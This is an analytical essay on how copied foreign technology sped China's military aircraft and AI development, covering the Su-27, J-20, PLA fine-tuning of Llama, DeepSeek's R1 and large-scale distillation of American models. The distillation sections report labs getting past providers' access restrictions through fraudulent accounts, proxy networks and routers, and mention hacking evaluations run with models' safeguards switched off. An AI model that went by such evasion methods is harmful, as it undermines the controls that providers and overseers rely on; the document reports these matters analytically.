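China did much better with a Russian fighter, the Su-27, which entered Soviet service in 1985. Western governments banned arms sales to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but post-Soviet Russia badly needed customers. The first 12 Su-27s arrived in 1992. A 1996 licence allowed Shenyang Aircraft Corporation to assemble 200 more for $2.7 billion, according to *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011). The head of Sukhoi, the Russian design bureau, negotiated the licence without Moscow's approval. It did not cover the engines, radar or electronics, which China had to buy from Russia.

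Shenyang built its first two aircraft so badly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them, and it finished only five in three years. By 2002 its work was good, and by late 2004 it had delivered 95. Russia then cancelled the remaining kits because it had discovered that China was breaking the contract by developing its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese radar and electronics.

Work on the J-11B seems to have begun in about 2003, and the first three prototypes were ready four years later, about 11 years after the licence. Chinese industry sources said roughly 90% of the parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. That figure may be too high, because since 2008 Russian authorities have caught several Chinese citizens trying to smuggle out Su-27 spares.

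Shenyang succeeded where Xi'an had failed largely because it got the practice that Rolls-Royce's advisers had recommended. It built about a hundred aircraft for an air force that wanted them, and Russians were there to correct its early mistakes.

Buying finished Su-27s saved China even more time. Its own modern fighter, the J-10, reached the air force in the mid-2000s, with Russian engines and a good deal of Israeli design help:

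time saved = mid-2000s − 1992 = more than ten years

That is how much sooner China had such a fighter. It saved much less time, if any, in learning to make one, because the J-11B arrived no earlier than the J-10.

Engines remained the weak point. *Old Jane's Article About WS-10*, a reposted piece from the defence publisher Jane's, records a test accident in 1997 and an engine failure in flight in 2004. Even after the WS-10 passed its life tests, China struggled to make it well in large numbers. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that Chinese engines in the J-11 at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Su-27. In 2011 Saunders and Wiseman wrote that the WS-10A approached the Russian engine's performance but took twice as long to reach the same thrust.

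China kept buying Russian engines while it worked on these faults. According to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, the Chinese accepted such troubles to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. About 120 J-11Bs were in service by 2015.

### Stolen files and similar shapes

The F-22 and the F-35 are American stealth fighters that entered service in 2005 and 2015. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. American intelligence documents that Edward Snowden leaked list radar and engine designs for the F-35 among the stolen data. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft. China also obtained parts of an F-117, the stealth aircraft whose designers had used Ufimtsev's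 theory, after one crashed in Serbia in 1999.

The theft is well established, but its effect on Chinese aircraft remains uncertain. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* cites Su's correspondence, his guilty plea and the timing of design changes as evidence that the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, has American features. The article concedes that the J-20 is obviously not a direct copy of the F-22, and that people in the Pentagon and the aviation industry still disagree about the link.

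China started the J-20 programme in the late 1990s, and a prototype was flying by early 2011. Its designers must have settled the basic layout before the last of the three intrusions, and probably before the second. Stolen files could still have helped them improve coatings, sensors or manufacturing, or avoid mistakes.

The shape of an aircraft is weak evidence of theft. Anyone can photograph an F-22 at an air show, and designers trying to deflect the same radar waves tend to choose similar angles. The J-35, China's second stealth fighter, resembles the F-35 but has two engines instead of one. The J-20 has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which the F-22 lacks. Gilli and Gilli take these as a sign of poor design, because canards can strengthen the radar echo from the front, but the designers may have accepted that drawback to make the aircraft more manoeuvrable. A fighter's outline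 also reveals little about its engines or software, which are harder to copy.

*Chinese Cyber Espionage* (Ellis, 2015), a thesis by a US Air Force captain, covered more than stealth fighters. It compared known cyber intrusions with the development of modern weapons in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Ellis concluded that most of the weapons had come from purchases, domestic research and traditional spying, and that hacking had supplemented these methods. Because she relied on public sources, she could count only intrusions that had been detected and disclosed.

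### Why complexity might make copying harder

Gilli and Gilli begin with the number of parts. By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part may interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of parts:

possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A machine with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software adds to the work. The F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

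They then argue that this raises the absorptive capacity an imitator needs, and that this capacity must be highly specialized. During the First World War, car makers could switch to building aircraft and tanks with much the same tools and skills. A modern car factory would be little help in building a stealth fighter, which can become easily visible to radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

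Finally, when nobody can predict how all the parts will behave together, engineers learn by testing and fixing, and much of the resulting know-how is tacit and spread among many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one F-35 engineer gets only a small part of the knowledge. Even the original maker can lose it. The United States needed about ten years and over $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

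If this is right, a rival with stolen blueprints must still build up its own industry and redo much of the testing, so it saves little time or money.

The part counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Soviet engineers copied the B-29, which had about 105,000 parts. A modern fighter may have only about three times as many, though the comparison is rough because a bomber is bigger than a fighter and people count parts in different ways. The arguments about software and fine tolerances are stronger, since the B-29 had nothing like either.

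### The Dreadnought and the F-22

To test the theory, Gilli and Gilli compare two countries trying to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with steam turbines and a main armament of only big guns, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been seriously building warships for only a little over a decade. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed turbine research and ignored intelligence about the British design.

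By their account, Germany still caught up within three to five years. Krupp, its leading steelmaker, produced six-inch armour about as strong as eight-inch British plate, and by 1910–11 German firms were making turbines as good as Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3% of German shells.

China had far more help and far more money. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior. It lacked its intended engines, which would let it fly faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in the exhaust (supercruise). One of those engines had exploded in a ground test in 2015. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but three of the four J-20s at its main air show in 2018 still had Russian engines.

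They also find that copying saved China little time or money. The J-20 took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22. Each J-20 cost $100–120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14% to 20%, but those prices give 16% to 30%. The price of one aircraft also leaves out most of the research, where an imitator would expect to save.

The equal development times are also weaker evidence than they seem. Lockheed had already built the F-117 when it designed the F-22, while China in the 1990s was still making fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. If a much weaker industry took no longer than the strongest one, something probably made up for its inexperience, and foreign technology is an obvious candidate. The same problem applies to the Soviet copy of the B-29, which took about as long as the original.

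Germany and China also started from different positions. Germany was behind in warships, but its steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world. Gilli and Gilli would reply that this supports their argument, because good steelworks were enough to build a battleship in 1910 but are not enough to build an F-22 now. With only two cases, it is hard to tell whether Germany caught up faster because battleships were simpler or because it had less catching up to do.

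### The argument with the critics

In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in the journal that had published the Gillis' article. The article had criticised Horowitz, among other scholars. He had written that specific technologies were not difficult to copy, and had warned that growing links between commercial and military technology might let armed forces quickly reverse engineer one another's systems. In his earlier work, he had treated reorganising a military to use a new weapon well as usually the greater obstacle.

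Gilli and Gilli deny that commercial industry helps this much. They point to Japan, which led the world in many high technologies in the 1980s and had worked with American arms makers for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C on which Japanese engineers had based it, and cost at least twice as much to produce.

Another political scientist, Robert Farley, objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everybody else. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis answered that stealth had spread remarkably slowly for a technology whose scientific principles date from the 19th century. This is a good answer about countries in general, but it is less reassuring about China, the rival that most worried the Pentagon.

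Mauro Gilli and his brother Andrea most often heard the objection that a country with enough political will can find a way to catch up. Mauro told Gady that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its best engines still blew up and nobody knew why. He said will and money could not replace experience, which takes a long time to gain. Andrea conceded that some countries might catch up eventually.

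### China's aircraft in late 2026

China has since solved much of its engine problem. A J-20 with domestic engines appeared in public in 2021, according to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026). The WS-15, designed to let the J-20 supercruise, entered mass production and service in the mid-2020s, according to *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (Air Power Asia, 2026). China showed the upgraded J-20A at a parade in September 2025. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that J-20As flew in formation at an air show rehearsal on 4 December 2026 and that the J-20 fleet is still growing quickly. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, though it still builds F-35s.

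Nobody outside China has reliable figures for how long the new engines last or how the J-20A's sensors compare with American ones. Li's article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has a strong incentive to present the aircraft favorably. But the doubt about the engines is now over how long they last, whereas in 2019 Gilli and Gilli could reasonably doubt that they would work at all.

The table gives the lag between several foreign fighters and their nearest Chinese equivalents.

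| Foreign fighter | Entered service | Chinese equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiG-21 | 1959 | J-7, approved for mass production in 1979 | 20 years |
| Su-27 | 1985 | J-11B, first prototypes about 2007 | 22 years |
| F-22 | 2005 | J-20, in service 2017 | 12 years |
| F-22 | 2005 | J-20 with WS-15 engines, about 2025 | 20 years |

Whether China narrowed the gap depends on which version of the J-20 counts as the F-22's equal. If the 2017 version counts, the lag nearly halved. If only the version with the intended engines counts, China was as far behind as it had been with the MiG-21, which is close to what Gilli and Gilli would expect. Saunders and Wiseman predicted in 2011 that the J-20 would enter service in about 2020. It entered service about three years earlier than that, but without the intended engines.

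The F-22 is also an old standard of comparison. China gained on the United States partly because the Americans had not yet put a successor into service. China is already flying candidates for the next generation. The largest, the J-36, has three engines and no tail, and first appeared in public in December 2024. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick 2026) describes video of a design that engineers are still refining. A teaching page from the Royal Australian Air Force cites two such Chinese programmes and concludes that China now leads innovation instead of following it. That conclusion is premature because the aircraft are still being tested, especially as the US Air Force announced in 2020 that it had secretly flown its own demonstrator. Still, Chinese engineers had no finished American fighter of this kind to take apart or photograph.

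Horowitz's work would suggest that good aircraft may not be enough. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a study by the analyst Ecklebe, who thinks Chinese experts put too much emphasis on the technology of American stealth warfare and too little on strategy and tactics.

### Copying, research and capacity

Foreign technology gave the PLA better weapons. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the PLA's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from abroad, but notes that advanced technology is hard to copy. Cheung and colleagues give most of the credit to the combination of foreign technology and Chinese industry's growing ability to use it.

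That ability came partly from China's own spending. Chinese universities awarded 1,900 doctorates in 1993 and 31,000 in 2010, nearly as many as American universities. China spent $22 billion on fighter engines in five years, far more than it had spent on the WP-6 in 20. The money seems to have worked, though Mauro Gilli was right that it would not work quickly.

Ordinary commercial goods also helped China design military aircraft. According to Saunders and Wiseman, Chinese engineers reportedly boasted that they had designed an improved JH-7 on supercomputers imported from the United States. Unlike a stolen blueprint, such a computer is just as useful for designing the next aircraft. Design software also cut the time to produce drawings for a two-seat J-10 from ten months to six.

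The most plausible explanation for China's progress is that copying helped to build an industry that could then do its own research. In the clearest example, Shenyang learned to build a modern fighter by assembling the Russian Su-27, and Chinese engineers then developed the J-11B, the carrier-based J-15 and the J-16 from the same family. The stealth programmes could draw on the people and suppliers who had gained experience on those aircraft. It is impossible to say how much later the J-20 would have arrived without them, but an industry that needed Russian technicians to rebuild its first two J-11s could not have designed a stealth fighter alone.

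Gilli and Gilli were right that China could not skip the slow work of building an industry. But they forecast that this work would protect the American lead for a long time, and Chinese engineers had already done much of it by 2019.

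## Open AI models, the Chinese military and rival laboratories

China's aircraft industry needed decades of practice before it could make full use of foreign designs. An open-weight AI model takes much less preparation. A researcher in Beijing can download one, run it the same day on suitable computers and train it further on local data. Researchers linked to the PLA were doing this by 2024. Their papers and the PLA's purchase requests show what Chinese officers and engineers wanted and tried, but not much about what their forces now use. The evidence about China's commercial laboratories is better because outsiders can test their models.

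### ChatBIT

Meta released its first Llama language model in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences described ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work and military conversation that they had built on Llama. Sunny Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) and a Reuters report both covered the project that November.

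The researchers started from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Cheung calls it a version of Llama 2, but he says it was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which fits the first Llama, while Llama 2 was trained on two trillion. Either way, it was a small model, and Meta had already released some about five times larger.

They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued the training on a small set of specialised examples. According to Reuters, the examples were about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a research executive at Meta, called this a drop in the ocean beside the trillions of tokens in a model's original training. But fine-tuning needs little data, because the model can already use language. It can also be very cheap. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers favour a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone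 and learns a small correction to each large table of them:

new table = original table + (tall, thin table × short, wide table)

A table in Llama-13B with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns holds about 26 million numbers. If the two small tables that make up the correction are eight numbers across, they hold about 82,000 numbers in total, or 0.3% as many.

ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other researchers had built on Llama, on military questions. For example, it correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. This is a weak test because the two scoring methods, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military text will tend to do well whether or not it reasons better. Vicuna was also far from the best model of 2024.

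ChatBIT's developers thought it was ready for military question-answering and operational support, but there is no public evidence that any unit has used it. Cheung's other military examples are also experiments. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, and their score improved by 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using it to control simulated troops.

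Llama probably saved ChatBIT's developers very little time. By September 2023 the Chinese companies Baichuan and Alibaba had released open-weight models of about the same size. If Meta had released nothing, the Academy's researchers could have fine-tuned one of those and published at about the same time. The main doubt is whether the Chinese models would have existed by then without Llama.

### What the PLA has asked for

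In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could compete with American models at mathematics and programming. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The study found PLA procurement documents that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and pilot projects already under way.

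The largest study of PLA purchasing covers 2023 and 2024, the two years before R1. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in those years. The requests included software to predict political unrest from news and social media, identify submarines in sonar data, calculate satellite orbits, and put one person's face on another's body in a video. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA is especially keen on software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because it thinks its own officers are weak at this.

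Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues take these as signs that the requests were for experiments and prototypes.

A PLA request proves only that someone wanted the technology, whereas the Soviet VPK's papers recorded both what designers had ordered and what they thought of it when it arrived. The PLA's requests also leave out classified work, and outsiders can't check them because the documents have disappeared from the internet and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite them individually.

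Many of the requests have little to do with models like Llama or R1. Recognising a submarine by its sound requires sonar recordings and a specialised program, and a chatbot's weights would not help much. Language models are more useful for translating documents, summarising news and drafting plans. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the CSET study found that the PLA was seeking to use DeepSeek's models for its operations even in this period. Probasco and colleagues point out that the Chinese language models the PLA uses were trained on American chips.

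### Llama after DeepSeek

By 2026 the PLA had little need for Llama. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models published that November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

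China's releases have also helped Russian forces. Wildeford cites a February 2026 analysis which found that Russian military developers were adapting DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for the war in Ukraine. The developers run the models on isolated computers for tasks such as analysing reconnaissance.

American models still reach PLA researchers by another route, distillation, which means prompting one model and using its answers to train another (Toner, 2026). *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters found cases of it in a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, thought outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that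 it could do the same job inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write examples for a program that sorts social media posts.

These were modest models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest of its family. Other papers in the review describe shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone. Engineers routinely do this with their own models, so those papers may not involve American technology.

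### What Chinese laboratories took from Llama

Llama was more useful to Chinese companies and universities than to the PLA. The first version was trained mostly on English text and often split a single Chinese character into several tokens. Within two months of its release, the researchers Yiming Cui, Ziqing Yang and Xin Yao had added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to its vocabulary, trained it further on Chinese text and published the result. Training a comparable model from scratch would have cost far more.

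Companies with more money borrowed the design and trained their own weights. In November 2023 an outside developer noticed that Yi-34B, by the Beijing company 01.AI, had Llama's structure with a few parts renamed. DeepSeek acknowledged in a January 2024 paper on its first language model that the design largely followed Llama's. Meta had described that design in a paper, so these companies could have built it without the weights, but the released model gave them a working copy to check theirs against, as the captured B-29s had for Tupolev's suppliers.

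This did not bring them close to the best American models. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 tests into a single index. Judging by its chart, Chinese models were about 26 points behind in September 2023, seven months after Llama's release, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. By January 2025, the gap was about three points. Llama had never been the best American model, so even a perfect copy would have been behind.

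By then help was flowing the other way too. Along with R1, DeepSeek released versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's answers.

### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, and the full version followed in December. A reasoning model works through a long series of written steps before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept o1's weights and training recipe secret and hid the full reasoning from users. But it announced that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also said that o1 did better the longer it spent thinking.

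DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Most American companies had not yet publicly matched o1, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

DeepSeek published both R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained them. The method starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times. A program scores the attempts, and the training makes the better ones more likely:

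advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the spread of the group's scores

If the model gets one attempt in four right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.43. The right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. With this method alone, an experimental version of R1 went from solving 15.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition to solving 71%.

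Other researchers quickly tried DeepSeek's method. Within a week, a group at Berkeley reported that a small model had taught itself to solve a number puzzle using about $30 of computing. Matching DeepSeek's results on a larger model was harder. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described their attempt in *DAPO*, a March 2025 paper. Their model first scored 30% on the mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with a model of the same size. They complained that DeepSeek and OpenAI had concealed important details. After they devised four changes of their own, their model reached 50%.

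So a strong team needed about two months to make up for what the paper had left out. The British physicists whom Collins interviewed had never got their laser to work from written sources alone. One likely reason for the difference is that a training method is a computer program, so a team can change one setting, run it again and share the code that works. But both groups had Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to start from, as well as a paper. Without existing weights, the Berkeley group would first have had to train a language model, which costs far more than $30.

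OpenAI had published far less about o1, and people still disagree about how DeepSeek followed it so fast. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. OpenAI, as quoted by Just Security, says DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. DeepSeek wrote in Nature in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though some were on the web pages it had collected.

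DeepSeek published the scoring method in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, so it can't have got the method from o1. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so anyone collecting its outputs got the answers without most of the steps. But DeepSeek could have used answers from o1 or older OpenAI models to prepare R1 for reinforcement learning, or to check R1's progress.

### Distillation on a large scale

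Distillation appeals to laboratories that are short of compute because they can pay once for an expensive answer and train on it many times. A former Alibaba engineer described it in roughly those terms to Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, two months after the o1 preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, having another OpenAI model translate them, and further training a large Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

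Many laboratories distil their own models, which is uncontroversial. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing ones, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. Anthropic says four Chinese companies gained access through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. According to SCSP, a Washington think tank, Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

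The joint House report of November 2026 goes further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data. It says Chinese developers hid behind fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from. The committees drew on company documents and classified briefings, though they were mainly investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

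By September, American investigators had made more specific allegations, including that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, according to Caixin Global (2026). Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had six or seven weeks at most to use the data. That is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, which is roughly what the investigators alleged, but too short to train a model of that size from scratch.

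Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations. China's government accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. When US officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign as unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

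Chinese laboratories almost certainly distil American models on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported it, and some Chinese researchers describe doing it in their own papers. Accounts differ on how much it has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Only the American companies can see their logs, and they compete with the firms they accuse. The logs also don't record what a customer did with the answers.

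Anthropic's counts are weak evidence against the idea that distillation explains most of China's progress. DeepSeek, the company that nearly caught up in January 2025, accounts for only about 0.3% of the exchanges. However, the counts cover different periods, and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers worried that laboratories relying too much on distillation would do less original work and have to wait for other people's breakthroughs. Malinovsky made the same complaint about Soviet engineers who copied IBM.

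### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Researchers usually express the lag in months, but its length depends on how they count. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure it, which R1 illustrates. SCSP puts R1 at about 139 on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024 and the full o1 scored 143 that December.

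- Measured from the next model above it, o1, R1 was one month behind.
- Measured from the next model below it, o1-mini, R1 was four months behind.
- Measured against a smooth trend, it was in between. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year, so a gap of three points was worth about two and a half months.

These are the main estimates in months:

| Source | What it compared | Period | Lag |
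|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, on its general index | From 2023 to about the start of 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, on its general index | January to about May 2026 | 4 months on average |
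| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Zhipu, and the best closed models, on hacking skills | Second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's figure is twice Epoch's for a similar period, but it covers only one model. According to Digital Today, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five subjects and found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

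The lag also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest American models in one test of website coding. It did much worse at hacking. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got these results.

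The hacking tests would matter more to a PLA cyber unit, and the gap on them was closing by the autumn. The joint House report cites an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Most published estimates of the lag exclude models that laboratories keep private, so they may understate the real lead.

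Some widely reported figures give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The percentages also shrink automatically as a test gets old, because a leader with nearly full marks has little room to pull ahead. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests to compare models from different years. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the jobs that made Anthropic's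 fortune.

Even Epoch's points are hard to convert into months. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was eight points, or seven months at the old rate of 14 points a year. Epoch measured a gap of four months, so the best closed models had probably begun improving faster. Kimi K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, a gap of about four months at the old rate or two and a half at the newer one.

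### How much time o1 saved DeepSeek

None of these lags is the time a release saved. Take OpenAI's release of o1, and treat R1 as the date DeepSeek reached the same capability:

time saved = the date DeepSeek would have had a model like R1 if OpenAI had kept o1 secret − January 2025

DeepSeek's history suggests that it could have matched o1 early without help from OpenAI. It had its reinforcement learning method by February 2024 and a strong base model by December. But several richer American companies had not publicly matched o1 by January 2025, even though they could study its preview. That could mean DeepSeek was unusually good, or that OpenAI's outputs helped it. The usual gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how much later DeepSeek might have matched o1 unaided.

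| Assumption | Unaided date | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek was already on course and gained nothing from o1 | January 2025 | None |
| It would have followed OpenAI's preview by the average Chinese lag, 7 months | April 2025 | About 3 months |
| It would have followed by the longest recorded lag, 14 months | November 2025 | About 10 months |

Three months is a fair central guess. The real saving may have been larger, because Epoch's average lag comes from years when Chinese laboratories could already read American papers, download Llama and question ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure unaided progress. The saving may also have been nothing. Nobody disputes R1's actual date, but the estimate shifts by ten months depending on the date chosen for DeepSeek reaching the same point unaided. Any gain came without o1's weights or training recipe, though OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked,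 said roughly how it trained one, and sold access to its answers.

The same uncertainty affects current arguments about slowing AI development. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, from its own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. If American laboratories paused, the homegrown part would keep growing, but Chinese laboratories would have no better American models to distil. A seven-month lag today could therefore close quickly or hardly at all, depending on which part is larger.

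The Chinese company Moonshot has estimated its pace without foreign help, although the help in this case is computing power. It usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in keeping that access, but if the estimate is right, overseas computing saves it at least six months on each major model. That is about twice the central guess for how much time o1 saved DeepSeek.

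## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most estimates of the time a recipient saved, from the Nene engine to OpenAI's o1, fall between zero and about four years. In the table, "inferred" marks a figure based on the dates of the nearest comparable project or supplier, because nobody has published a better one.

| Case | What passed | Route | What the recipient already had | Time saved | Who estimated it | Did the gap close? |
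|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nene engine, 1946–48 | 55 engines, factory tours | Legal sale | German jet engines, good designers | About 2 years | British ministers | Apparently, by 1954 |
| B-29, 1944 | Three bombers | Emergency landings | Airframe designers, a large engine | 2 to 4 years | Inferred from a Canadian historian's date | Partly |
| Sidewinder, 1958 | A missile, perhaps plans | Battlefield find, perhaps spying | A heavier missile in development | Perhaps 1 to 2 years | Inferred | Unclear |
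| Soviet atomic bomb, 1941–49 | Bomb design, the Smyth Report | Spying, publication | Strong physicists, little uranium | 1 to 3 years | Holloway, Flerov | Mostly |
| Ufimtsev's theory, 1962 | A method of calculation | Published book | Computers, money, an eager customer | Months to a few years | Inferred | The recipient took the lead |
| IBM software, 1967–73 | Manuals, programs, some machines | Open supply, secret purchase | Few programs, weak chip factories | About 2 years | Inferred | No, it widened |
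| Chipmaking equipment, 1970s–80s | Over 2,500 major machines | Largely smuggling | Trained engineers | Most of a 6-year cut in the lead | US defence officials | Partly, by 1985 |
| Bearing grinders, 1972 | 164 machines | Licensed sale | A working missile industry | Probably under 2 years | Inferred | Unclear |
| Propeller mills, 1981–84 | Eight machines, training | Illegal sale | Experienced submarine yards | About 2 years, for propellers only | Inferred | Partly |
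| F-18 radar | Design documents | Spying | A radar project under way | About 5 years | Soviet ministries | Unclear |
| East German industry, 1970–89 | Almost 190,000 items | Spying | Weaker versions of the same industries | 1 to 9 years of productivity growth | Inferred from two economists' results | No |
| Spey engine, 1975 | Licence, machine tools, training | Legal sale | Older jet engines | Probably none | Inferred | Partly, through later engines |
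| Su-27 fighter, 1992–2004 | Fighters, kits, teaching | Legal sale | Fighters of 1950s and 1960s design | Over 10 years to own one, little to make one | Inferred | Partly |
| F-22 and F-35 files, 2007–11 | Design data | Hacking | A stealth fighter under way | Unknown | Nobody | Partly |
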